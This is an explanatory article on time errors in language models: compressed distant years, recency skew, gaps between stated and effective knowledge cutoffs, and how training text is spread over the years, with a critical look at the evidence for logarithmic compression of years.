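# How language models misplace events in time: compressed eras, recency skew and uncertain knowledge cutoffs

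## In what ways can a language model be wrong about time?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It has no clock, so unless a user or an application supplies the date or connects it to a search engine, everything it writes about time comes from the documents it was trained on. Those documents cover some years much more fully than others, and they end some time before the model reaches its users. Researchers have measured four kinds of error about time in these models. Uneven coverage is an obvious possible explanation for all four, but each needs to be measured separately.

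*Temporal compression* means treating equal spans of time as shorter the further they lie from some reference year. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years between 1525 and 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the models, the formula that best predicted the ratings uses the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025 and, for two past years, takes the difference between the logarithms. On that scale, 1900 and 2000 are 1.61 apart, while 1525 and 1625 are only 0.22 apart. The experiment did not cover the Middle Ages, but the same formula would put 1100 and 1200 only 0.11 apart.

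Models can also give outdated answers to questions about facts that change. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Cristiano Ronaldo, who played for Real Madrid in 2012 and for Juventus in 2019. Someone who asks for his club without giving a year presumably means his current one. For *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues collected some 20,000 questions of this sort, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model, scored best when they marked its replies against the answers that were correct in 2019, although its training data ran up to September 2022. *Recency skew* is the predominance of recent years in training text and the resulting bias towards those years in a model's answers. The Llama 2 result indicates that this bias may favour a well-documented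 recent year over the latest one.

A model can also lack knowledge of events that its training data are supposed to cover. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. It lists a *stated cutoff* (the developer's own date for the end of the training data) of July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. But the model's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 out of 2 for events from September 2023 onward, ten months before the stated cutoff. The date up to which a model shows knowledge of a given source or topic is its *effective cutoff*. When asked where its knowledge ended, the model gave September 2021, its *self-reported cutoff*.

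Finally, an assistant may get the current year wrong. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with ten differently worded requests for the current year. After the first step of assistant training, both gave 2023 every time. A user who asks in 2026, with no date in the prompt, can expect an answer three years out of date.

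A model can show both compression and recency skew. Recency skew means that much of the training text, and many of the model's answers, fall on recent years, while compression means that the model has trouble telling distant years apart. Dense text may help a model distinguish recent years, because more documents record what set 2012 apart from 2013. Li and colleagues looked for the stretch of years where neighbouring years received the lowest similarity ratings. Five of the twelve models showed a relatively clear one, at 2010, 2011, 2012, 2020 and 2024. The exact years deserve little weight, since other properties of the numbers also affect the ratings, but all five lie in the well-documented recent past. The models also rated future years as more alike than past ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to the shortage of documented events that would distinguish them.

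### Training and probing

Developers train a language model on a *pretraining corpus*, a collection of web pages, encyclopaedia articles, books and other text that can run to trillions of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one; the OLMo 2 models, for instance, split "2002" into "200" and "2". At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Dates in the text are treated like any other tokens. Training generally ignores the record of when a document appeared, as Dhingra and colleagues point out. Sentences that place the basketball player LeBron James at the Cavaliers and at the Lakers therefore compete as continuations of the same words, and the model may end up with low confidence in either.

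This stage produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. An early step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on prompts paired with suitable replies. This sequence is still current practice. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its Transparency Hub as pretrained on large, diverse datasets and then post-trained to make it an effective assistant.

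Post-training complicates any test of what a model knows about time, because its examples also contain years and can teach the model to refuse questions. Pęzik and colleagues note that an assistant may decline questions about events after a declared cutoff even though its pretraining corpus covered them. So a refusal from an assistant is weaker evidence of missing data than a failure by its base model would be.

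One way around refusals is to measure how well a model predicts existing text instead of asking it questions. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of a text, so a lower value means better prediction. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) computed perplexity for monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles and took the month with the lowest value as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The method needs the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold when they offer a model only as an online service.

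Other measurements go inside the model. A language model processes its input through a stack of *layers*, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, the *activations*. A *linear probe* is a regression that predicts some property from those numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

f(h) = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Researchers fit w and b on examples with known answers, such as the year of an event, and then check the predictions, ideally on held-out examples. Li and colleagues fitted separate probes to different layers, which let them track how the information about two years changes from layer to layer.

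A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, replaced part of the activations for one year with the corresponding part for a different year and checked whether the model's choice of verb tense changed to match.

### Order versus spacing

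A model may have events in the right sequence and still misjudge the intervals between them. Two statistics separate these abilities. *Spearman rank correlation* replaces every value by its rank (earliest, second earliest and so on) and measures how well two rankings agree. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. *R²*, the coefficient of determination, depends on the sizes of the errors:

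R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average year for every event.

Suppose that five events took place at intervals of 200 years, and that two probes estimate their dates. The figures are invented.

| True year | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1500 | 1300 |
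| 1300 | 1550 | 1100 |
| 1500 | 1600 | 1500 |
| 1700 | 1700 | 1700 |
| 1900 | 1900 | 1900 |
| **Spearman correlation** | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **R², estimates taken as they stand** | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| **R², after fitting a straight line** | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Probe A puts every event in the right order, so its Spearman correlation is perfect, but it squeezes the early events together, shrinking the 200 years between 1100 and 1300 to 50. Its squared errors add up to 232,500, against a total sum of squares of 400,000, which gives an R² of 0.42. Probe B swaps the two oldest events and dates the other three exactly, so its Spearman correlation is slightly lower but its R² is much higher.

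Many studies first fit a straight line that converts one set of values into the other, with a free slope and starting point, and then compute R² from the remaining error, as in the last row. Li and colleagues do this when they compare similarity ratings with theoretical distances. The fitted line absorbs any overall shrinkage, so only uneven spacing counts as error. By this measure, Probe A's R² rises to 0.90, higher than Probe B's, although its raw estimate for the year 1100 is four centuries too late. A high R² of this kind can therefore occur even with considerable compression. Detecting compression requires comparing rival scales, such as ordinary years and logarithmic distance from a reference year, to see which fits better.

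### The dates of a text and the end of knowledge

Much confusion about what a model has learned from a given year comes from mixing up three dates that every document has: the date it is *about*, the date it was *written*, and the date it was *crawled*, or collected from the web for a training corpus. For example, Pęzik and colleagues ask in one of their sample questions what Sir Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 census of the United Kingdom (he appeared to be holding a séance). The question comes from news coverage of January 2022. That text is about 1921, was written in 2022, and might have been crawled in 2023 or later.

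The date of crawling is the easiest to establish and the least informative. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training corpora draw on, releases its collections in dated batches, and a new batch contains a lot of old text. RedPajama's developers trained the model on batches from 2019 to 2023 and on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but Cheng and colleagues found that it predicted the 2019 version of Wikipedia best. This was partly because newer batches contained old copies of articles, and partly because the deduplication software missed copies that differed slightly.

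A text can also be about a different year from the one in which it was written, and datasets differ in which year they record. Dhingra and colleagues use a news corpus labelled with publication dates and factual queries labelled with the years in which each answer held. *Text density* means the amount of training text about a given year, regardless of when it was written. Because people keep writing about a year after it ends, the last year before a cutoff has had the least time to accumulate text. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this was why Llama 2 did worse on 2022 than on 2021, but they left checking the training data to later work. Data from OLMo 2 is consistent with this explanation. The year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 in one stage of its pretraining data and 2010 in the other, although the data ran to 2023.

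The end of a model's training data can differ from the end of its reliable knowledge. Anthropic's *Models overview* defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the training data cutoff as the broader range of the data used. In May 2026, it listed a reliable knowledge cutoff of May 2025 and a training data cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6. The dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were January 2025 and July 2025, and both dates for Claude Opus 4.7 were January 2026. Because the gap varies between models, users can't calculate one date by subtracting a fixed number of months from the other. Anthropic gives these dates without explaining how it arrives at them. The October 2026 version of the *Models overview* still distinguishes the two cutoffs.

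The present keeps moving after a model's reliable knowledge and training data end. A person who used Opus 4.6 in May 2026 was working a year past the end of its reliable knowledge and nine months past the end of its data. The model's parameters contain no information about that interval, so it affects neither the year the model names when asked nor the year at which its verbs switch from past to future.

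A language model can be wrong about time without mentioning a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, about manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The model based its guidance on older, less protective American thresholds. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms per decilitre as its limit in February 2024, and the model's answer included no warning that its information might be out of date.

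## How is text spread over the years?

Text density is low for distant centuries, climbs steeply after about 1800, peaks some years before the training data end, and then falls. Different collections provide evidence for different parts of this curve. Wikipedia covers the last thousand years, OLMo 2's open training data cover the years around the peak, and digitised books show how writing about a single year builds up and fades.

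### From the year 1000 to the present

In *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions*, Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues (2017) counted the years mentioned in Wikipedia's accounts of national history. They used the "History of" article for each of the 193 UN member states, in 30 language editions, and every article those pages link to. They collected all four-digit numbers between 1000 and 2016, about 17 million in total. Between 60% and 80% of them are years since 1800, and very few are before 1500.

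The years since 1800 make up only about a fifth of the range (217 of 1,017), so an average year since 1800 has roughly 6 to 15 times as many mentions as an average year between 1000 and 1799. The true gap is probably wider. When human coders checked a sample of the numbers in context, the results implied that about 24% of the supposed eleventh-century dates were something else, often a height or a population figure of 1,000. The coders found no such errors for the twentieth century.

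The climb is uneven, with peaks in mentions around the Napoleonic Wars, the two World Wars and the 2000s. Coverage also varies by place. The timelines of European countries contain many decades with unusually heavy coverage, while those of the pre-Columbian Americas and Oceania contain far fewer. The subject explains part of the tilt towards recent centuries, since most articles about nation states cover modern times in more detail, but Wikipedia's biographies also favour recent times. *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, a 2012 paper on estimating when texts are set, found that the birth years of the people in its collection of biographies were heavily skewed towards recent times.

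### The peak in a training corpus

To find the peak, van Adrichem and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for the phrase "In [year]" for each year from 1900 to 2100. They preferred this phrase to bare four-digit numbers because "2008" alone may be a price or a part number.

| Training stage | Type of data | Most frequent year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, stage 1 | Large general web corpus | 2008 |
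| Pretraining, stage 2 | Smaller, curated collection | 2010 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with suitable replies | 2023 |

The pretraining data run to December 2023, so their peaks come 15 and 13 years before the end. The fine-tuning data have no such lag, and they contain few dates. When van Adrichem and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example containing a number of 1,000 or more, 76% of the examples remained, so at most about a quarter mention a modern year in digits.

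Counting the phrase "In [year]" is an imperfect way to measure text density. A news story from 2022 rarely needs to say "In 2022", because its readers know what year it is, but a biography written later often does. The count therefore favours text written after the events, and probably understates how much text there is about the latest years. A search for year numbers can also miss a lot of text. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) collected new or changed articles from Wikipedia snapshots taken in different years, and fewer than 2.5% of them contained the year of their own snapshot. The OLMo 2 counts are good evidence that density falls before the cutoff, but weaker evidence that it peaks in exactly 2008 or 2010.

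### Counts by date of writing

Most other counts for web corpora use the date a page was written or crawled, and they place most of the text closer to the cutoff. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a cleaned collection of web pages gathered in 2019. For a random million of its web addresses, the researchers looked up when the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, first recorded each one. They estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. The method is rough because the Archive had recorded only about 65% of C4's addresses and sometimes reached a page months after it appeared. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applied a similar method to samples from several corpora. Pages from the previous five years dominated two of them, RedPajama and OSCAR, while others held more text from the early 2010s and before.

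These figures are weak evidence of which years the pages discuss. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) found that a collection of disaster reports was more concentrated in recent years than the events it described. Of the reports with a known publication year, 73% appeared between 2010 and 2021, but only 45% of the dated events took place in that period. Only 67 of the dated reports came out before 2000, but 778 event records refer to disasters before then, because later reports revisit them as case studies. More than a third of the documents had no known publication year, but the contrast is large.

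Another drawback of crawl dates is that the amount of text in each batch depends on how the crawler was run as well as on the growth of the web. *RedPajama* (2024) reports far fewer documents in the Common Crawl batches from 2014 to 2016 than in later ones, with up to a tenfold difference for German. It also reports a sudden drop in unique documents between 2014 and 2017, which its developers attribute to a different list of starting addresses. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found a rise at the end of this dip in three newer corpora. In 2017 the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. Common Crawl had widened its coverage that year by adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites, so the increase came largely from the crawler rather than from a change in what people were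 writing.

### How mentions of a year rise and fade

The best-known study of how writing about a particular year changes over time is *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (Michel, Shen and colleagues, 2011). It used about 5.2 million books scanned by Google, some 4% of all books ever published. For each year from 1875 to 1975, the study measured how often its four digits appeared as a share of all the words in each year's books. "1951" was rare until just before 1951. Its frequency then soared, stayed high for three years, halved over the next fifteen, and declined more slowly after that.

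Mentions of a given year appeared to decline faster over time, and Michel and colleagues concluded that "we are forgetting our past faster with each passing year". The frequency of "1880" fell to half its peak by 1912, 32 years later, while "1973" fell to half its peak by 1983, only ten years later.

*Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) casts doubt on the idea that the shorter half-lives of year mentions reflect faster forgetting by society at large. Scientific publications make up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century, and their many citations name years without describing what happened in them. In a later version of the fiction collection, from which Google had filtered out most of the scientific text, the peaks for successive years no longer rise. Mentions of each year in fiction still increase rapidly and then decline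 gradually, although novels mention years much less often.

These half-lives also describe a year's share of all words, whereas a language model trains on the words themselves. The Google collection grew from 60 million words for 1800 to 1.4 billion for 1900 and 8 billion for 2000. The twentieth-century growth averages about 1.8% a year, or 30% over fifteen years. At that rate, if a year's share of all words halves in fifteen years, its yearly mentions fall by only about 35%. The total amount of text about that year keeps growing, because new mentions add to the old ones.

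A text collection tends to contain fewer mentions of its final years than of earlier ones, as Pechenick and colleagues' comparison of books from the 1930s and 1940s illustrates. They ranked words by how much each contributed to the difference between the two decades. The years "1940" to "1947" all made the top ten, with earlier years contributing more than later ones, while "1948" came 15th and "1949" came 34th. Writers in the 1940s had the whole decade to mention 1940 but hardly any time to mention 1949.

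### A toy model of the falling edge

A simple calculation shows how such a delay can produce a peak before the cutoff. It is a toy model, and its numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that half of all the text that will ever exist about an event appears within a year, half of the remainder in the following year, and so on. The share written after t years is then

s(t) = 1 − 2^(−t)

This gives 6% after one month, 29% after six months, 50% after a year and 75% after two. If every year eventually received the same amount of text, older years would always be better documented, and there would be no peak. So suppose also that the eventual amount of text per year of events grows by 20% annually. Relative to the eventual amount for the moment of the cutoff, the text available about a moment t years earlier is

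D(t) = 1.2^(−t) × (1 − 2^(−t))

D is 0.27 at six months, 0.42 at one year, 0.52 at two, 0.51 at three and 0.39 at five. Setting the derivative to zero gives the exact peak:

2^t = 1 + ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 4.80, so t = log₂ 4.80 ≈ 2.3 years

With a training cutoff at the end of 2025, the best-documented moment would fall in September 2023. Later moments have less text because most of it had not been written by the cutoff, and earlier moments have less because people wrote less about them.

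The timing of the peak depends heavily on both assumptions. If half the text appears within h years and the annual growth factor is g, the peak lies h × log₂(1 + ln 2 / (h × ln g)) years before the cutoff.

| Annual growth in text | Half appears in 3 months | Half appears in 1 year | Half appears in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 5% | 1.5 years | 3.9 years | 12.8 years |
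| 2% | 1.8 years | 5.2 years | 21.7 years |

Daily news probably belongs near the left of the table, since Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) cite evidence in *No News is Good News* that engagement with a news article fades quickly after it appears. The ten-year half-life matches the one Michel and colleagues measured for "1973", and the 2% growth rate is close to that of their book collection. Different kinds of text within one corpus may therefore peak at quite different distances from the cutoff.

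At 20% growth, however, no choice of h moves the peak back by more than 5.5 years, so the original growth assumption can't account for OLMo 2's gap of 13 to 15 years, though slower growth could. Another possible cause is that web corpora combine crawls from many years. DCLM-Baseline, for example, includes crawls from 2013 to 2022. If the toy model keeps its original assumptions but draws equal amounts of text from ten crawls made a year apart, the peak moves to almost ten years before the last crawl, because all ten crawls contain text about the years before the first one, but only the last can contain text about the final year. The phrase "In [year]" is also more common in retrospective writing, which would push the measured peak back further.

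*KoAGE* (2026), a study of what language models know about newly coined Korean words, suggests that the falling edge affects current models. It pooled the results of five models released in 2025 and 2026. Among words that already existed at a model's cutoff, accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points for each additional year the word had been in use, after controlling for how often the word appeared in a reference corpus. Accuracy also rose with the number of mentions. The corpus is a stand-in for the models' training data, so the separate effect of age may partly reflect mentions that the corpus missed.

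### What undated training does with uneven text

In 2021, Dhingra and colleagues gave an early account of two problems that this spread creates. They used *averaging* for the low confidence that results when undated statements conflict, like those about LeBron James's team. The other problem, *forgetting*, arises because web collections hold fewer old documents than recent ones, as the web keeps growing and people update old pages. A model may therefore fail to memorise facts that were true only in a period with few documents.

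To test whether a model averages across the years in its training text, the researchers continued training T5, a Google language model, on equal numbers of news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. One version saw the articles without dates, and another saw them with a label such as "year: 2014" in front. On fill-in-the-blank questions about facts that change, the undated version scored 28.1 and the dated version 29.6, out of 100, based on word overlap with the correct answer. The undated version did well on facts that stay true for a long time and worse on those that last less than five years. When it got a question wrong that the dated version got right, it often named whoever had been most prominent over the whole training period.

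The evidence for forgetting came from nine other models, each trained on the articles of a single year. Their scores fell quickly on questions about other years, and more steeply for later years than for earlier ones. Their additional training included little text about those other years, a harsher condition than the thin coverage most past years get in a web corpus. The averaging experiment used equal amounts of text from every year, so it shows that undated training causes problems even when text is spread evenly over the years.

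Thomas and colleagues found the same asymmetry on more recent web data. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three corpora and tested it on text from the other years. Prediction got worse as the gap between the training and test years grew, and more so when the test text was newer than the training text. Extra text from 2010 is therefore a poor substitute for missing text from 2022.

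## Do models judge distant years to be closer together?

Some models appear to judge distant years to be closer together, although the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Most of it comes from the similarity ratings in *The Other Mind*, which Li and colleagues released in July 2025 and published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They argue that larger models judge years according to the Weber–Fechner law, a principle of human perception.

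### From weights to numbers

Weber's law concerns the smallest difference that a person can notice between two stimuli, such as two weights or two lights. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, writes it as

ΔS / S = k

where S is the size of the stimulus, ΔS is the just-noticeable difference and k is a constant. Suppose that someone can only just tell 100 grams from 110. With a weight of one kilogram, the same person would need a difference of about 100 grams.

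In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner added the assumption that every just-noticeable difference increases the sensation by the same amount. As *Entropic Time, Psychophysics, and Deformed Neural Dynamics* (2026) sets out, a small change in sensation is then proportional to dS/S, and integration gives

Ψ = A ln(S / S₀)

Here Ψ is the strength of the sensation, S₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can detect and A is a constant. Equal ratios therefore feel like equal steps, so going from 100 to 200 grams feels as big a change as going from 200 to 400.

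*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models for this pattern, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model rated the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the researchers compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The first is based on logarithms and is almost exactly 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so 10 and 20 are 0.5 apart, but 500 and 510 are 0.02 apart. The second is *edit distance*, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. It doesn't depend on numerical size, so 100 and 200 are only one edit apart.

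On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced logarithmic distance with the ordinary difference between the numbers, the combined share fell to 57%. So the models compressed large numbers, but they also treated numbers partly as strings of digits. Writing the numbers in the form int(785), which marks a whole number in code, weakened the influence of the digits but didn't remove it.

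This mixture can cause practical errors. In one test, models had to choose which of two test tubes, with a compound at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. Across thousands of such three-digit problems, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the tube with more similar digits (685 in this example) 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

### Three distances between years

Li and colleagues adapted this method to the years 1525 to 2524, which gave a million ratings per model. As a control, they repeated the experiment but called the same digits "numbers" instead of "years". They converted each rating into a distance by subtracting it from 1, and tested how well three formulas predicted these distances.

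The first is the difference of logarithms, |ln i − ln j| for years i and j. The second is edit distance. The third is the formula mentioned earlier, based on the logarithm of each year's distance from a reference year R. Its full form also covers future years:

- |ln|R − i| − ln|R − j|| if both years fall on the same side of R
- ln|R − i| + ln|R − j| if R lies between them

With R set to 2025, the years 1600 and 1700 are 425 and 325 years away, so the distance between them is ln(425/325), or 0.27. The years 2000 and 2010 are 25 and 15 years away, so the distance between them is ln(25/15), or 0.51, which is nearly twice the distance between 1600 and 1700.

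| Pair of years | Difference of logarithms | Edit distance | Logarithmic distance from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 and 1700 | 0.061 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1900 and 2000 | 0.051 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 2000 and 2010 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1999 and 2000 | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 2000 and 2050 | 0.025 | 1 | 6.44 |

If models compressed years just as they compress other numbers, they would judge 1900 and 2000 to be slightly closer together than 1600 and 1700, because the ratio between the later years is smaller. The reference formula predicts the opposite, with a much larger effect. Ratings of years a century apart can therefore distinguish the two explanations.

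Between 1525 and 2524, the logarithm of a year rises almost in a straight line, so the difference of logarithms gives nearly the same results as counting the years between two dates. A good fit in this range therefore indicates roughly even spacing, whereas in Marjieh and colleagues' range of 0 to 999 it indicated strong compression.

### How well the formulas fit

The table shows the R² of each formula, with the best fit for years in bold. It omits edit distance for the "number" ratings.

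| Model | Years: difference of logs | Years: edit distance | Years: log distance from 2025 | Numbers: difference of logs | Numbers: log distance from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | **0.58** | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | **0.58** | 0.71 | 0.49 |
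| Qwen2.5 1.5B | **0.23** | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.01 | 0.03 | **0.04** | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | **0.44** | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | **0.63** | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | **0.43** | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | **0.31** | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | **0.48** | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | **0.54** | 0.63 | 0.65 |

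The reference formula fits best for six of the ten models whose year ratings had any measurable relation to the formulas. Its fit is better than that of the difference of logarithms by at most 0.09, and for Qwen2.5 3B every fit is close to zero.

The table only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern emerges as models grow. The two smallest Llama models don't show the pattern and the two larger ones fit it clearly, but the fit is no better at 70B than at 8B. Among the Qwen models, the fit peaks at 14B and falls by half at 72B.

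The comparison between "years" and "numbers" is better evidence that the models treat years differently. In all ten models, changing the word from "number" to "year" improved the reference formula's fit relative to that of the difference of logarithms. The digits were identical in both conditions, so edit distance alone can't account for the change. But most of the change came from the difference of logarithms fitting worse. The reference formula's own R² rose in only three models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and fell in the other seven.

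### The dividing line at 2025

The formula is built around the present, so it is odd that it predicts ratings of plain numbers at all, and odder that in seven models it fits them better than it fits ratings of years. This is probably because of how it handles pairs of years on opposite sides of 2025.

About half of the million pairs combine a past year with a future one. For those pairs, the formula adds two logarithms instead of subtracting them, which gives an average distance of about 10.4, compared with about 1 for pairs on the same side of 2025. About 94% of the variation in the formula's distances therefore depends on whether the two years fall on the same side, and compression within the past or the future has very little influence on the fit. The formula even puts 2000 and 2050 more than twice as far apart as 1525 and 2000, which are 3.00 apart.

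A model could therefore match the reference formula fairly well by giving low similarity ratings to any pair with one past and one future year. Going by the first digit would have much the same effect, since dividing the years at 2000 instead of 2025 classifies about 95% of pairs the same way. Even evenly spaced ratings, with no compression, would give the formula an R² of about 0.69, higher than any model achieved on either task.

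Evenly spaced ratings would fit the difference of logarithms almost perfectly, though, so the six models that favour the reference formula must not be spacing years evenly. They may be compressing the distant past, separating past from future, or both. Repeating the fit with only pairs of past years would test compression much better and would need no new ratings.

The formula also treats past and future symmetrically, so it puts 2040 and 2050 exactly as far apart as 2000 and 2010. This conflicts with the higher similarity of future years noted earlier. A single reference year with equal compression on both sides is therefore at best a rough description.

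### Neurons that respond to years

Li and colleagues also looked for the pattern inside the ten open models. A *neuron* in a language model is a unit that produces a single number, its activation, for each token. The researchers gave each model inputs such as "Year: 1-8-7-4" and "Number: 1-8-7-4". They selected neurons that responded much more strongly to the "year" version on average, and more strongly to it for over 95% of the values. Typically between 0.67% and 1.71% of a model's neurons met both criteria, mostly in the middle and later layers.

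For each model, they then averaged the activations of the 1,000 neurons with the largest differences. In several models, the average was lowest at a particular year and rose on either side of it, most clearly in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Neurons that responded only to numerical size would be unlikely to produce such a dip, so this result supports the idea of a reference year.

The evidence for logarithmic compression is less convincing. The researchers fitted each layer's activations to the logarithm of the distance from 2025, separately for past and future years. Their best example, layer 71 of the 80 layers in Qwen2.5 72B, reached an R² of 0.756 for past years. But the same test would give an R² of 0.77 if activation rose by the same amount for every year further back from 2024 to 1525, because a straight line correlates strongly with a logarithm over this range. The result is therefore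 no evidence for a logarithmic response over a linear one. The shape of the curve could still favour the logarithm, but showing that would require fitting both and comparing them.

Li and colleagues also used linear probes to predict the three distances from each layer's activations while the models rated pairs of years. In the Qwen models, the difference of logarithms was easiest to recover in the early layers, and the reference distance in the later ones. In the larger Llama models, the reference distance became as easy to recover as the difference of logarithms only near the last layers. Li and colleagues interpret this as a progression from representing years as numbers to representing them as points in time. But the probes had to predict the same distances as before, so a layer that only distinguished past from future would also score well on the reference distance.

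### Years in embedding models

Ratings depend on how a model interprets the question, so a measure that doesn't involve a question is useful. An *embedding model* turns text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Li and colleagues ran every year from 1525 to 2524 through three such models and measured how closely the lists for each pair of years pointed in the same direction.

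| Embedding model | Difference of logs | Edit distance | Log distance from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.49 | 0.53 | **0.64** |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.45 | 0.54 | **0.57** |
| Gemini-embedding-001 | 0.37 | **0.54** | 0.52 |

The researchers also drew two-dimensional maps that preserve these distances as closely as possible. Years in the distant past bunch together on the maps, as do years in the distant future. This bunching is more direct evidence of compression than the R² values, which again depend heavily on the division at 2025. It also makes it less likely that the rating prompt alone caused the compression.

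Digits remain a problem here, because edit distance fits better than the difference of logarithms in all three models, and better than the reference distance in Google's. Li and colleagues take the maps as a sign that the training text has an uneven temporal structure. But the maps alone can't establish that uneven text density is the cause, since the way an embedding model has learned to handle digits could also shape them.

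### Is the reference year really 2025?

In these fits, Li and colleagues set the reference year to 2025 for every model instead of estimating it from the ratings. They explain in the peer-reviewed version that estimating it gave uninterpretable results because of "inseparable confounding signals". The fits therefore show how well 2025 works, but not whether it works better than 1990 or 2050.

The choice of reference year has little effect on the compression of the distant past but a large effect on distances between recent years. Moving the reference year to 2010 changes the distance between 1600 and 1700 only from 0.27 to 0.28, but roughly doubles the distance between 1990 and 2000, from 0.34 to 0.69.

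The separate estimates mentioned earlier came from sliding a five-year window along the years to find where similarity ratings were lowest, on the theory that a model should distinguish most finely between years near its own present. Five models had a clear minimum, at 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. The other seven did not.

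Digits could influence these estimates, because moving from 2009 to 2010 or from 2019 to 2020 changes two digits at once, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the models compared only digits, similarity should be lowest around 1999 and 2000, where all four digits change, and none of the five estimates falls there. The estimates still span 14 years, which makes it hard to claim that the models share a reference point at 2025.

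Other ways of measuring which year a model treats as the present give different answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that in sentences beginning "In [year] there", the Llama 3.1 8B base model stops preferring past-tense verbs at 2022. That is closer to the end of its training data, in December 2023, than 2010, the year the window method gave for the 70B assistant. The two models differ in size and training, so the gap doesn't prove that either method is wrong. But the reference year for similarity ratings may not be the year a model treats as the present in other tasks.

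### Evidence from numbers and durations

No published study appears to have replicated the year ratings, and all twelve models date from 2024 or early 2025. Later work has mostly examined how models represent other quantities. However, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether calendar years lie along a straight line in a model's activations across five languages. It covers only 1990 to 2024, too short a period to show whether models compress distant centuries. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) report that historical years form a smooth curve inside models, which they attribute to patterns in the text.

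The evidence of logarithmic compression is stronger for plain numbers. Cacioli measured how far apart Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B place 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in their activations. In Llama's best layers, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fit better than even spacing for lengths and for durations from one second to one year, in all 16 of the later layers in both models.

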